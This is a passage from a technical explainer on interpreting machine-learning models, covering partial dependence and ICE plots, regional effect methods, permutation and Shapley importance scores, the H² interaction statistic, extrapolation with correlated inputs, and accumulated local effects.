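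Of the other two averaged surfaces, the one for x1 and x3 (averaged over x2) equals x1, and the one for x2 and x3 (averaged over x1) is zero everywhere. Both match the default slices, so an analyst with all three averaged heatmaps would conclude that the switch does nothing.

### An effect that averages to zero

Averaging can completely hide the effect of a strong input. If a model has the form f̂(s, c) = g(s)·h(c), its partial dependence on s is g(s) times the mean of h. This has the same shape as g up to a scale factor, unless the mean of h is zero, in which case it is flat however much g varies.

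Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, built a test around this case. They simulated three independent normal inputs and an outcome

Y = x1²·x2·(1 + x3) + noise

where x1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, x2 has mean −1 and standard deviation 1.5, and x3 has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.8. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is small next to the signal.

Liu and Hiabu fitted three kinds of model. XGBoost is a popular program for boosted trees, and they used 10 to 100 trees of depth 3. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a sum of one-input curves and low-order interaction terms. Their own method, Tensor Separation Learning (TSL), builds its predictions from products of one-input curves. They tuned each kind of model over 20,000 trials, each time training on 10,000 fresh rows and scoring the model by its error on another 50,000. They then trained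 the best version of each on 100,000 new rows and plotted its partial dependence on x1. All three curves were close to zero throughout.

The arithmetic explains why. For the true function,

PD(x1) = x1² · E[x2] · E[1 + x3] = x1² · (−1) · 0 = 0

More data or better tuning would not have helped, because a more accurate model's curve would be even closer to zero. Yet x1 matters a great deal, since without it the best possible model could explain only a third of the variance of the true function. For a single row, the prediction follows the parabola a·x1², where the row's other inputs determine a = x2·(1 + x3). Across rows, a has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.44, so moving x1 from 0 to 2 changes a typical row's prediction by about 5.8, upwards for some rows and downwards for others.

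The test is artificial, and Liu and Hiabu chose the mean of x3 to make the cancellation exact, but a partial cancellation can also mislead. If x3 had a mean of −0.9, the averaged curve would be −0.1·x1², which looks negligible beside individual parabolas that are typically about 14 times as steep. The EBM is weaker evidence than the other two models because the true function contains a three-way interaction, and a model limited to pairwise interactions could capture at most 54% of the function's variance. Part of what the EBM's curve misses is therefore missing from the model itself.

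Heatmaps recover some of the lost information. The averaged surface for x1 and x2 is blank, for the same reason as the curve. The averaged surface for x1 and x3 is −x1²·(1 + x3), which shows that x1 matters, and the one for x2 and x3 is x2·(1 + x3). The default slices do worse here. The x1-x2 slice is blank because x3 is held at its median of −1, and the x2-x3 slice is blank because x1 is held at its median of 0.

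Liu and Hiabu's remedy is to change the model. Each stage of TSL is the difference between two products of positive curves, and they plot the partial dependence of each product separately. Positive curves can't cancel within a product, and a combined measure of their size recovered the parabola in x1. But this works only for models built this way, so someone who already has a forest or a neural network needs another method.

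Liu and Hiabu also saw averaging flatten an effect in real data on California house prices. The curves for latitude and longitude from XGBoost and the EBM mostly rose or fell steadily, while those from TSL kept peaks near Los Angeles and the Bay Area. Liu and Hiabu attribute the difference to XGBoost and the EBM storing location as a joint effect of both coordinates, so that averaging over one blurs the effect of the other.

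### One curve per row

Goldstein and colleagues proposed a simple reply to masking, which is to draw the curves before averaging them. For row i, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is

ICEᵢ(x) = f̂(x, cᵢ)

that is, the prediction for that row as the displayed input takes each value x and the row's other inputs stay put. The partial dependence curve is the average of the n ICE curves. The software has already computed all of them on the way to the average, so plotting them costs no extra predictions.

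In the masked test, the ICE curves for x1 are parabolas, some opening upwards and some downwards, and their average is flat. Goldstein and colleagues used a similar example with straight lines. They simulated 1,000 rows from Y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + 10·x2·[x3 ≥ 0] + noise, where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and trained a boosted-tree model. The slope in x2 is +5 for about half the rows and −5 for the rest. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, although a scatterplot of Y against x2 showed a clear X shape. The ICE plot showed two groups of lines, one rising and one falling.

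The running example is less extreme. Each row's ICE curve for x1 is a line with slope 1 + 4·x2·x3. The 60% of rows with the switch off have slope 1, the same as the average curve. The slope varies with x2 in the other rows, and 15% of all rows have a negative slope, so their predictions fall as x1 rises.

ICE curves often start at very different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. The centred version subtracts each curve's value at a reference point x*:

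centred ICEᵢ(x) = f̂(x, cᵢ) − f̂(x*, cᵢ)

All curves then pass through zero at x*. Goldstein and colleagues recommend setting x* to the smallest or largest observed value of x. If x* is the smallest, every curve starts at zero, and its height at any larger x is the change in that row's prediction from x* to x.

They applied this to a random forest that predicts the median home price of census tracts around Boston. The partial dependence on the age of the homes was almost flat, with perhaps a slight decline. The centred ICE curves spread out in both directions, and the differences between them reached about 14% of the full range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested a cause. Older homes tended to have higher predicted prices in tracts with more rooms than the median, and lower predicted prices in tracts with fewer. A further plot showed the slope of each curve, with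 the standard deviation of the slopes underneath. The slopes differed at ages above about 60, and age had almost no effect below that.

Parallel ICE curves show that one slice is enough for the rows plotted. The average alone can't show this, because parallel curves and crossing curves can have the same average.

ICE plots show that the curves differ, but not which input is responsible. Colouring the curves by another input helps if the analyst guesses the right one, but there may be dozens of candidates, and the colours blur together when several inputs are involved. Thousands of curves also overlap into a solid band, so the scikit-learn example draws only 50, picked at random.

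### Splitting the data until the curves agree

Regional effect plots automate the guess. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, search for groups of rows whose ICE curves have the same shape, and then draw one partial dependence curve per group. They centre each ICE curve by subtracting its own mean across the grid, which removes differences in height. For a group of rows N, they measure the disagreement that is left:

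R(N) = Σₖ Σᵢ (centred ICEᵢ(xₖ) − centred PD_N(xₖ))²

The sums run over the grid points xₖ and the rows i in N, and PD_N is the average curve of that group. R(N) is zero when all the curves in the group are parallel. The algorithm then works like the training of a decision tree:

1. For every input other than the displayed one, and every threshold on it, divide the rows into those below and those above.
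2. Compute R for both parts and add the two numbers.
3. Keep the split with the smallest sum.
4. Repeat inside each part, and stop when a further split would gain too little.

The share of the original R that the splits on an input remove is a measure of how strongly it interacts with the displayed one. (The H² statistic, which belongs with the importance scores, measures interaction strength without drawing any regions.)

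Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on a random forest of 500 trees, trained on 500 simulated rows with six inputs. In the simulated data, the slope in x2 depended strongly on x3 and more weakly on the sign of x1. The algorithm split first on x3, which removed 83.5% of the disagreement, and then on x1 in both halves, which removed another 14%. These shares are roughly right, since x3 accounts for 80% of the variation in slope in the true function and x1 for 20%. The algorithm never split on an irrelevant input.

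For a forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the partial dependence on age falls until about 20 and then levels off. The algorithm split passengers mainly by sex, class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival drops steeply from birth until an age of 20 to 30. For women in the upper or middle class, or with expensive tickets, it stays high at every age. The splits removed 64% of the disagreement, so the regional curves still average over passengers whom the model treats differently.

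The search is greedy. It picks the best split at each step without looking ahead, so it can miss an input that becomes useful only after another split. In the running example, with x1 as the displayed input, splitting on the switch first removes none of the disagreement, because the average slope in x1 is 1 in both groups. Splitting on x2 at zero removes 30%, and an analyst who stopped there would not learn about the switch. Splitting both halves on the switch then removes another 45%.

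REPID defines this criterion only for a single displayed input, but it would do better on whole surfaces. Each row has its own surface over x1 and x2, but this example has only two distinct surfaces, so one split on the switch would reduce the disagreement to zero. The two regional heatmaps would then be the two slices, x1 and x1 + 4·x1·x2.

REPID finds a separate set of regions for each displayed input, so a report on ten inputs may need ten different ways of dividing the data. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, which avoids this. The analyst chooses which inputs to display and which inputs the algorithm may split on. Among the candidate splits, GADGET chooses the one with the smallest total R across the displayed inputs, so every plot uses the same regions. REPID is the special case with one displayed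 input and all the others available for splitting.

One test of GADGET uses 500 rows in which the slope in x1 is 3 when x3 is positive and −3 otherwise. A small neural network fit this well, with an R² of 0.94 on 10,000 new rows, but its partial dependence on x1 was nearly horizontal. A single GADGET split, at x3 ≈ 0, removed almost all the variation between rows in the effects of all three inputs.

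In theory, enough splits reduce the disagreement to zero, provided that the inputs available for splitting include every one that interacts with a displayed input. In practice this may take too many regions for anyone to read the plots, so the analyst has to choose between a short list of regions and accurate curves. Trees are also known to be unstable, and a slightly different sample may give different thresholds. The REPID simulations gave stable interaction scores over 30 repetitions, which is some evidence that the ranking of inputs is stable but weaker evidence that the exact borders of the regions are.

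### Disagreement behind a heatmap

ICE curves have no direct equivalent for two displayed inputs, because each row would need its own surface and a plot can't usefully overlay 5,000 of them. ICE plots in scikit-learn support one input only. An averaged heatmap can therefore look the same whether every row follows the averaged pattern or hardly any do.

One remedy borrows the standard deviation from Goldstein and colleagues' slope plot. The analyst can centre each row's surface by its own mean, then draw a second heatmap of the standard deviation across rows in each cell. If this heatmap is zero everywhere, the averaged surface has the right shape for every row used. In the running example, the standard deviation is 1.96·|x1·x2|, which is zero along the two middle lines and 1.96 at the corners, where the averaged values are only ±2.6 and ±0.6. The second heatmap needs no new predictions because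 the averaged heatmap already required them all.

Even together, the two heatmaps don't show how predictions are distributed within a cell. At the corner with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, 60% of rows have a prediction of 1 and 40% have −3. Their average of −0.6 and standard deviation of 1.96 would fit a single broad cluster equally well. A histogram of the predictions in that cell would show the two groups, and colouring its bars by the switch would show what separates them.

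## Variable importance and interaction scores

A heatmap shows only two inputs at a time, so analysts usually start with importance scores, which measure each input's influence on the model. Several such scores are in common use, and they can give very different results for the same fitted model. An input may rank second on one score and get zero on another.

Permutation importance requires observed outcomes because it measures how much the model's accuracy depends on an input. Sensitivity indices, the usual Shapley scores and scores based on partial dependence need only predictions. They measure how much an input changes the prediction, whether or not the change improves accuracy.

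### Permutation importance

Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001. It destroys the information in one column and measures how much worse the model then predicts:

1. Compute the model's average error on rows with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle the column of xⱼ, leaving the outcomes and all other columns in place.
3. Compute the average error of the same model on the shuffled data.
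4. Subtract the first error from the second.

Write x₋ⱼ for all the inputs except xⱼ, and x̃ⱼ for a shuffled value. With squared error, the score is

PIⱼ = mean of (y − f̂(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ))² − mean of (y − f̂(x))²

The model isn't retrained, so each input needs one extra round of predictions. The result depends on the shuffle, so software often repeats the shuffle and averages the results.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after shuffling an input by the original error, instead of subtracting the two, and call the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling the input doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the input. The ratio can be below 1, for example when a model treats an input as raising the outcome but the input lowers it.

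The ratio is easy to read, but it depends on the noise in the outcomes. Suppose a model has learned the running example perfectly. With a noise variance of 1, the ratios for x1, x2 and x3 are 3.1, 2.4 and 1.9. With a variance of 0.25, they are 9.4, 6.7 and 4.4. The differences are 2.09, 1.42 and 0.85 in both cases.

### Training rows or held-out rows

Permutation importance uses outcomes, so its value depends on which rows the analyst shuffles. Suppose the outcomes in the running example are noisy, and a least-squares fit has picked up an accidental slope of 0.5 in a fourth input, x4, which is uniform on [−1, 1] and has no effect on the outcome. The model is then f̂ = f + 0.5·x4.

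On the training rows, the extra term 0.5·x4 matches some of the noise and lowers the squared error by 0.083, the variance of the term. Shuffling x4 makes the term raise the error by the same amount, so the permutation importance is 0.17. On new rows, the term raises the error by 0.083 both before and after the shuffle, so the importance is zero on average. The importance of x4 on the training rows therefore reflects noise that the model memorised.

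Breiman's version avoids this by scoring each tree on its out-of-bag rows, which are the rows left out of that tree's random sample. It scores each tree before and after the shuffle and averages the differences over the trees. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025), versions for other models typically use the training error instead, to save computation. An analyst who has kept some rows out of training can avoid the problem without extra computation by shuffling those rows.

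### Scores that use only predictions

Two scores come from the study of computer simulations, where the analyst controls the inputs and can make them independent. For a fitted model they are

- first-order index: Sⱼ = Var(E[f̂ | xⱼ])
- total index: Tⱼ = E[Var(f̂ | x₋ⱼ)]

The first-order index is the variance of the main effect of xⱼ. For the total index, the analyst fixes every other input at the values in one row, lets xⱼ vary, computes the variance of the prediction and averages this variance over the rows. The total index includes every interaction that involves xⱼ. Analysts often divide both indices by the variance of f̂ to get shares. With independent inputs, the first-order indices add up to at most the variance of f̂, and the total indices add up to at least that variance. Both sums equal the variance of f̂ when f̂ is additive.

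The total index takes little computation. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give a formula that they credit to Jansen. For independent inputs it becomes

Tⱼ ≈ ½ · mean of (f̂(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ) − f̂(x))²

Computing the total index requires the same predictions as permutation importance but no outcomes. In the example with the accidental slope, the total index of x4 is 0.083 on any set of rows. The model uses x4, even though x4 doesn't improve its predictions on new data.

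*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) scores an input by how much its partial dependence curve varies, since unimportant inputs tend to have flat curves. The score is the standard deviation of the curve's values, or a quarter of their range for a categorical input. In a linear model with coefficients of 3 and −5 on two inputs with the same range, the second input scored about 1.65 times as high as the first, close to the exact ratio of 1.67. On house sales in Ames, Iowa, the score gave nearly the same ranking as the one built into the paper's boosted-tree model, although two of the top three inputs swapped places.

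When the inputs are independent, the variance of an input's partial dependence curve is its first-order index. This variance therefore misses any effect that averages to zero over the other inputs. In the running example, the curves for x2 and x3 are flat, so both inputs score zero.

### Scores from ICE curves

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, avoid the cancellation by computing the standard deviation of each row's ICE curve before averaging over the rows. If one row's prediction rises with xⱼ and another's falls by the same amount, both add to the score. The score can't be smaller than the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve, because averaging the curves first never adds variation.

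They also report how much the standard deviations vary from row to row. A large spread means the strength of the input's effect depends on the other inputs, but it doesn't identify which ones. The calculation uses the predictions made for an ICE plot, so it takes more computation than the total index, which needs only one altered prediction per row for each input.

In the running example, the mean ICE scores of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.84, 0.46 and 0.49, and the spreads are 0.59, 0.71 and 0.43. The mean puts x3 slightly ahead of x2, whereas the total index puts x2 well ahead, at 0.71 against 0.43. The reason is that x2 has a large effect on 40% of the rows and none on the others, while x3 has some effect on almost every row. The total index squares the effects before averaging, so it gives more weight to the few large ones. For independent inputs the two are linked exactly:

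Tⱼ = (mean ICE score)² + (spread)²

For x2 this is 0.21 + 0.50 = 0.71.

A third number is the correlation between each row's ICE curve and the partial dependence curve. For x1, the correlation is +1 for 85% of rows and −1 for the 15% whose predictions fall as x1 rises. The correlation is undefined when the partial dependence curve is flat, as it is for x2 and x3. Palar and colleagues advise against interpreting the correlation when the partial dependence curve's standard deviation is less than 0.5% of the mean ICE score.

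### Why permutation importance is twice the total index

In the running example, the permutation importances are exactly double the total indices. This always happens with squared error and independent inputs when the model is perfect (f̂ = f) and y = f(x) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is unrelated to the inputs.

Before the shuffle, the average squared error is Var(ε). After it, the error on a row is ε + f(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) − f(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ). The noise is unrelated to the difference between the two values of f, so the average squared error is Var(ε) plus the average squared difference. Subtracting the error before the shuffle removes the noise:

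PIⱼ = E[(f(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) − f(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ))²]

This is twice the formula for the total index, because the expected squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is twice its variance. With the other inputs fixed, f(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) and f(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ) are two such draws. Borgonovo and colleagues prove the identity for a model that predicts every outcome exactly. They also prove a version for dependent inputs, which requires redrawing xⱼ from values that are plausible given the other inputs.

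Real models are imperfect, and the same algebra shows what happens then. On held-out rows with independent inputs,

PIⱼ = 2·E[Cov(f, f̂ | x₋ⱼ)]

The total index depends only on how f̂ varies with xⱼ, while permutation importance depends on how much f̂ and f vary together. Comparing the two scores gives a rough check on the model. For the accidental slope in x4, the total index is positive and the permutation importance is zero. A model that halves every true effect, f̂ = 0.5·f, has a quarter of the true total index but half of the true permutation importance, so the ratio of permutation importance to total index is 4, instead of 2 when f̂ = f. A held-out ratio well below 2 suggests that the model exaggerates an input's effect, and a ratio well above 2 suggests that the model understates the effect.

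### Shapley scores

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are the inputs. Suppose the inputs join a group one at a time, and that each group u has a worth v(u). The Shapley value of xⱼ is the rise in the group's worth when xⱼ joins, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could join. With d inputs this is

φⱼ = Σ [|u|!·(d − |u| − 1)! / d!] · (v(u with xⱼ) − v(u))

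where the sum runs over all groups u that do not contain xⱼ, and |u| is the number of inputs in u.

The most popular version explains one prediction at a time. It defines the worth of a group of inputs as the partial dependence on those inputs, evaluated at the row's values. The scores for a row add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. A global score has to combine the scores across rows. A plain average would be zero for every input because positive and negative contributions cancel, so analysts usually average the absolute values or the squares. Zhu and Apley point out that the resulting scores no longer add up to a meaningful total.

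Another version, credited to Song and colleagues (2016), divides up the variance of the prediction. A group's worth is the expected variance that remains when every input outside the group is fixed. For a single input, this is the total index.

In the running example there are six possible orders. In two of them x2 joins first and adds its total index, 0.711. In one it joins after x3 but before x1, and adds 0.284. In the other three, x1 has already joined and accounts for all the variance by itself, so x2 adds nothing. The average is (0.711 + 0.711 + 0.284)/6 = 0.28. When the inputs are independent, the average can also be calculated more simply by dividing the variance of each functional ANOVA term equally among the inputs in it. For x1 this gives 0.333 + 0.284/2 + 0.427/3 = 0.62.

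### The scores and the default heatmap

The table gives every score for a model that has learned the running example perfectly.

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2.09 | 1.42 | 0.85 |
| Total index | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| First-order index (variance of the partial dependence curve) | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, sharing the variance | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Shapley, mean absolute value | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
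| Mean ICE score | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The first four rows are in squared units of the outcome and the last two are in its ordinary units, so only the order and ratios of the scores are comparable across all six. The Shapley scores that split the variance of f add up to that variance, 1.04, with shares of 59%, 27% and 14%.

The default heatmap of x1 and x2 holds the switch x3 at its mode of 0 (off) and shows no effect of x2. Yet the permutation importance of x2 is 1.42, more than two-thirds that of x1. Both results are correct because the heatmap describes only rows with the switch off, where shuffling x2 doesn't change the predictions. The importance comes entirely from the 40% of rows with the switch on, where shuffling x2 raises the average squared error by 3.56, and 0.4 × 3.56 = 1.42.

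If an input's importance score and heatmap conflict, an analyst can recompute the score using only rows close to the held values. Here the importance of x2 drops to zero on the rows with x3 = 0. A high score beside a flat heatmap is therefore a reason to try other held values, though the score may also come from interactions with inputs that aren't on the heatmap.

x2's first-order index of zero is also correct, because changing x2 for every row at once leaves the average prediction unchanged. A manager who must choose one value of x2 for the whole fleet of machines would be right to ignore it, provided that x1 is chosen independently of x2. But deleting x2 because of this score would lose 68% of the variance.

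### Interaction scores

Importance scores don't identify which inputs work together. The best-known score that does is the H² statistic, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It relies on the fact that if xⱼ and xₖ don't interact, their joint partial dependence surface is the sum of their two separate curves. With all three centred at zero, the statistic is

H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PDₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

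where the sums run over the rows of data. H² is the share of the surface's variance that the two curves miss.

For x1 and x2 in the running example, the surface is x1 + 1.6·x1·x2 and the curves are x1 and 0. The curves leave out the 1.6·x1·x2 term, so H² = 0.284/(0.333 + 0.284) = 0.46. For x1 and x3, the surface is x1 and H² is zero. For x2 and x3, the surface is flat and H² is undefined (0/0). As on the averaged heatmaps, the switch x3 appears not to interact with either x1 or x2.

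Friedman and Popescu give two other statistics that detect this. One tests whether an input xⱼ interacts with any other input, by comparing f̂ with the sum of the partial dependence on xⱼ and the partial dependence on all the other inputs together. It is 0.68 for x1, 0.68 for x2 and 0.41 for x3. The other tests for a joint interaction among three inputs, and is also 0.41 here. They recommend finding the inputs that interact first, then the pairs, then the triples. Software often starts with the pairs, which in this example would miss the role of the switch.

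Another remedy is to measure the interaction in each row's own surface before averaging, as Palar and colleagues do for curves. For each row, the analyst removes the main effects from its surface over the two inputs and computes the variance of what remains. Averaged over the rows, this variance is 0.71 for x1 and x2, and 0.43 for each of the two pairs that include x3. This method uses the same predictions as the averaged heatmaps.

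H² is slow to compute because the joint surface must be evaluated at every row, and each evaluation averages over every row. With 5,000 rows, that is 25 million predictions for each pair. Sampling rows reduces the time but makes the estimates noisier. In one example from *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021), the computation took 79 seconds for a forest with 17 inputs, even with only 20 sampled rows.

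### How normalising H² reverses rankings

Ranking pairs of inputs by H² can be misleading because H² divides by the variance of the joint surface. If a model has learned almost nothing about two inputs, both the numerator and the denominator are close to zero, and their ratio can be large by chance.

Inglis and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated rows. Five of the ten inputs affected the outcome, and only x1 and x2 interacted. H² computed from a random forest was high for the x1-x2 pair, but it also indicated strong interactions among the five irrelevant inputs. These mostly disappeared when they dropped the denominator, averaged the numerator over the rows and took the square root. This unnormalised score has the same units as the outcome and is 0.53 for x1 and x2 in the running example.

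The unnormalised score avoids only the problem caused by division. Inglis and colleagues tested two inputs that had separate effects but were strongly correlated (about 0.92), and the unnormalised score also showed a moderate interaction between them that the true function didn't contain.

In November 2026, Gao and Sun measured how much dividing by the denominator in H² matters. They trained boosted-tree models on 10,000 rows, using twelve functions with known interactions, and repeated each run with 32 random seeds. They measured Recall@15, the share of the truly interacting pairs that a score ranks among its top 15. H² achieved 0.48. On the same models, the score without the denominator achieved 0.88, about as good as a method that uses the structure of the trees (0.87).

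Write Δ for the interaction part of the surface's variance and M for the part due to main effects. Then

H² = Δ/(M + Δ)

while the unnormalised score depends on Δ alone. If pair u has a larger Δ than pair v, H² reverses their order exactly when M/Δ is larger for u than for v. A strong interaction between two inputs with large main effects can therefore rank below a tiny interaction between two inputs that do almost nothing.

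Gao and Sun give an extreme example with four independent inputs, each equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability. The true function is 10·x1 + x1·x2, and the fitted model adds a very small error term, ε·x3·x4. For x1 and x2, Δ is 1 and M is 100, so H² is 1/101. For x3 and x4, M is zero, so H² is 1 for any nonzero ε. H² therefore ranks the false interaction above the real one, and reducing ε doesn't correct this because H² doesn't depend on the scale of the surface.

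In the simulations, 88% of the non-interacting pairs in the top 15 by H² joined two irrelevant inputs. In one run with 435 pairs, the ten interacting pairs had the ten highest unnormalised scores, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H².

Functions with many irrelevant inputs are the worst case for H², so the gain would probably be smaller on a dataset with a few well-chosen inputs. Friedman and Popescu (2008) designed H² to detect interactions, including weak ones, and suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model instead when only influential interactions matter. That variance is the same for every pair, so dividing by it ranks the pairs in the same order as the undivided score. In the running example, this version gives 0.27 for x1 and x2.

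### Using scores to choose heatmaps

The R package vivid (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2022) shows both kinds of score in a single heatmap with one row and one column per input. The diagonal shows importance and the other cells show interactions. By default, vivid uses permutation importance, averaged over four shuffles, and computes the interaction scores from at most 500 rows. Because it takes the training data, its permutation scores can be high for inputs that only helped the model memorise noise. The package can also reorder the inputs so that important ones, and those with strong interactions, appear in the top left corner.

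This heatmap is useful for comparing models. On the Boston house price data, the share of lower-status residents was the most important input in both a random forest and a boosted-tree model, but the strongest interaction differed. It was between that share and the crime rate in the forest, and between that share and nitrogen oxide pollution in the boosted model.

The vivid package discards pairs whose interaction score is below a cutoff and draws averaged heatmaps of the rest, arranged so that neighbouring plots share an axis. With 13 inputs, there are 78 pairs, and keeping the top 10% leaves about eight. Choosing pairs by interaction score is better than ranking a forest's inputs by importance, as plotmo does by default. In a model of cervical cancer risk, Inglis and colleagues found that the number of past sexually transmitted diseases and the number of sexual partners both had low importance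 but a strong interaction score, so ranking by importance alone would have dropped both.

The averaged heatmap for that pair, however, was flat and showed no sign of an interaction. In their model of college enrolment, three inputs scored highly both for importance and for interaction with one another, yet the surfaces looked like sums of separate effects. The inputs were highly correlated, and Inglis and colleagues concluded that the interactions were probably spurious. A high interaction score is therefore a reason to draw a heatmap, which may show that the score was wrong.

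The cutoff is also a matter of judgement. For the cancer model, Inglis and colleagues chose 0.08 after looking at a histogram of the scores, and this left eight pairs. Neither a cutoff nor a fixed number of pairs separates real interactions from fitted noise, so Gao and Sun check whether a second model, trained on separate data, learns the same pattern.

The kind of heatmap should match the score. H² and its unnormalised version are computed from averaged surfaces, so a high score should be visible on an averaged heatmap but may not be visible on a conditioned one. In the running example, x1 and x2 have the highest score on both versions, so they are the pair to plot. The one-input statistic of 0.41 for x3 suggests that this pair needs a separate heatmap for each position of the switch.

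## Predictions far from the data, and surfaces that avoid them

Slices, averaged surfaces and shuffled columns all run the model on artificial rows, which take some input values from one source and the rest from another. These rows look ordinary if the inputs are independent, but if the inputs are dependent, a row may describe a case that never occurs, like the house with no heating type. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women, and the importance score includes the predictions for both.

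Shuffling one column can make rows unlike the real data very common. Suppose two normal inputs have the same mean, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their values differ by less than 0.88 in 95% of real rows, but by more than that in over half of the rows after one column is shuffled.

Training never penalised bad predictions for input combinations far from the data, because it had no outcomes there to compare them with. Held-out rows don't help either, since they come from the same population as the training rows. Hooker and Mentch, among others, therefore argue that a summary should use only input combinations that resemble the data.

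### What a forest predicts where it has no rows

In one of Hooker and Mentch's simulations, the outcome was y = x1 + noise, so x2 had no effect. Both inputs were uniform on [0, 1], with a correlation of about 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest on 200 rows and repeated this 100 times. On a heatmap of x1 and x2, the true function has vertical contours. The forest roughly reproduced them in the diagonal band where the rows lay, but its contours became more diagonal outside the band, as though x2 mattered. Shuffling x2 created rows that filled the whole square, so many of them fell where the contours were wrong.

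The cause is the way trees divide up the inputs. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in a leaf, and with two inputs each leaf is a rectangle. The bottom right corner of the square, where x1 is high and x2 is low, contains no rows, so a leaf that covers it must extend to where there are some. A leaf that extends upwards includes rows where both inputs are high, so it correctly predicts a high outcome. A leaf that extends to the left includes rows where both inputs are low, so it predicts a low outcome. Both kinds of leaf occur because x1 and x2 are near copies, so a split on x2 fits the training rows almost as well as a split on x1. The forest averages the two kinds and predicts something in between.

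An exaggerated version makes the effect on the scores easy to calculate. Suppose half the trees split only on x1 and half only on x2, and that each half reproduces its own input closely. The forest is then roughly

f̂ = (x1 + x2)/2

With a correlation of exactly 0.9 and noise-free outcomes, this model has an R² of 0.95 on new rows. At x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1, it predicts 0.5, but the true value is 0.9. The permutation importance of x2 should be zero, but it is 82% as large as that of x1.

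Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small neural networks on the same kind of data and found that predictions varied much more between networks away from the diagonal band than within it. A network's error in an empty corner may therefore go in either direction, whereas a forest's is partly predictable. Hooker and Mentch compare this to high-degree polynomials, which can oscillate widely beyond the range of the data.

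### Correlated inputs rise in the rankings

A larger simulation had ten inputs, all uniform on [0, 1], and a linear true function. The coefficients were 1 for x1 to x5, 0 for x6, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x7 to x10. Only x1 and x2 were correlated. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest, a neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 rows and ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

When x1 and x2 were independent, all three models ranked the inputs in the order of their coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient as x1 and x2, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The linear regression kept the correct order. For a least-squares fit, the permutation importance of an input is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, so it doesn't depend on the correlation.

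A linear regression extrapolates to the same strange rows as the forest, but it does so correctly here because the true function is linear. Misleading scores therefore require both dependent inputs and a model that extrapolates incorrectly, which is usually a flexible one.

In a variant where x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8, Hooker and Mentch varied the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. The exaggeration disappeared with more rows when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, the exaggeration shrank, but the two inputs still ranked too high.

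The stretched leaves explain how x2 can receive importance that belongs to x1, but not why both inputs gained importance in this simulation. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated inputs together carry a stronger signal, so the forest splits on them more often and fits their effect more closely near the ends of the range.

### The empty corners of a heatmap

The same mechanism determines the colours in the empty corners of a heatmap. If a forest predicts ozone from temperature and sunlight, and its training data include few hot, dark days, its prediction for such a day mixes ozone levels from hot, sunny days and cool, dark ones, in proportions that depend on the splits. The corner looks as smooth as the rest of the heatmap, and its colour is plausible because a forest never predicts outside the range of its training outcomes.

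Empty corners are the easiest gaps to notice because they are visible in a scatterplot of the two displayed inputs. A conditioned surface can also extrapolate in the middle of the plot. Suppose the inputs include the date, and the data cover two calendar years in a northern city. The default heatmap of temperature and humidity holds the date at its median, which is around New Year, so it describes 1 January. Warm, humid days are common in the data, but none falls near 1 January, so every warm cell is an extrapolation.

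Averaged surfaces dilute this problem without removing it. At 30°C, partial dependence combines sensible predictions for summer dates with extrapolated ones for winter dates.

Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only where the plotted value is plausible given the row's other inputs. This works in a simulation, where the distribution of the inputs is known, but with real data the analyst has to estimate it. They warn against averaging only the solid parts, because the average would include the effects of correlated inputs, as the average prediction among real rows does.

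### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems by averaging changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. Apley and Zhu introduced the method in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. For one input xⱼ, it works as follows:

1. Divide the range of xⱼ into K bins, usually at quantiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of rows.
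2. For each row, make two predictions, one with xⱼ at the lower edge of the row's own bin and one with xⱼ at the upper edge. Leave the other inputs as they are, and subtract the first prediction from the second.
3. Average the differences within each bin. This average is the local effect of xⱼ in that bin.
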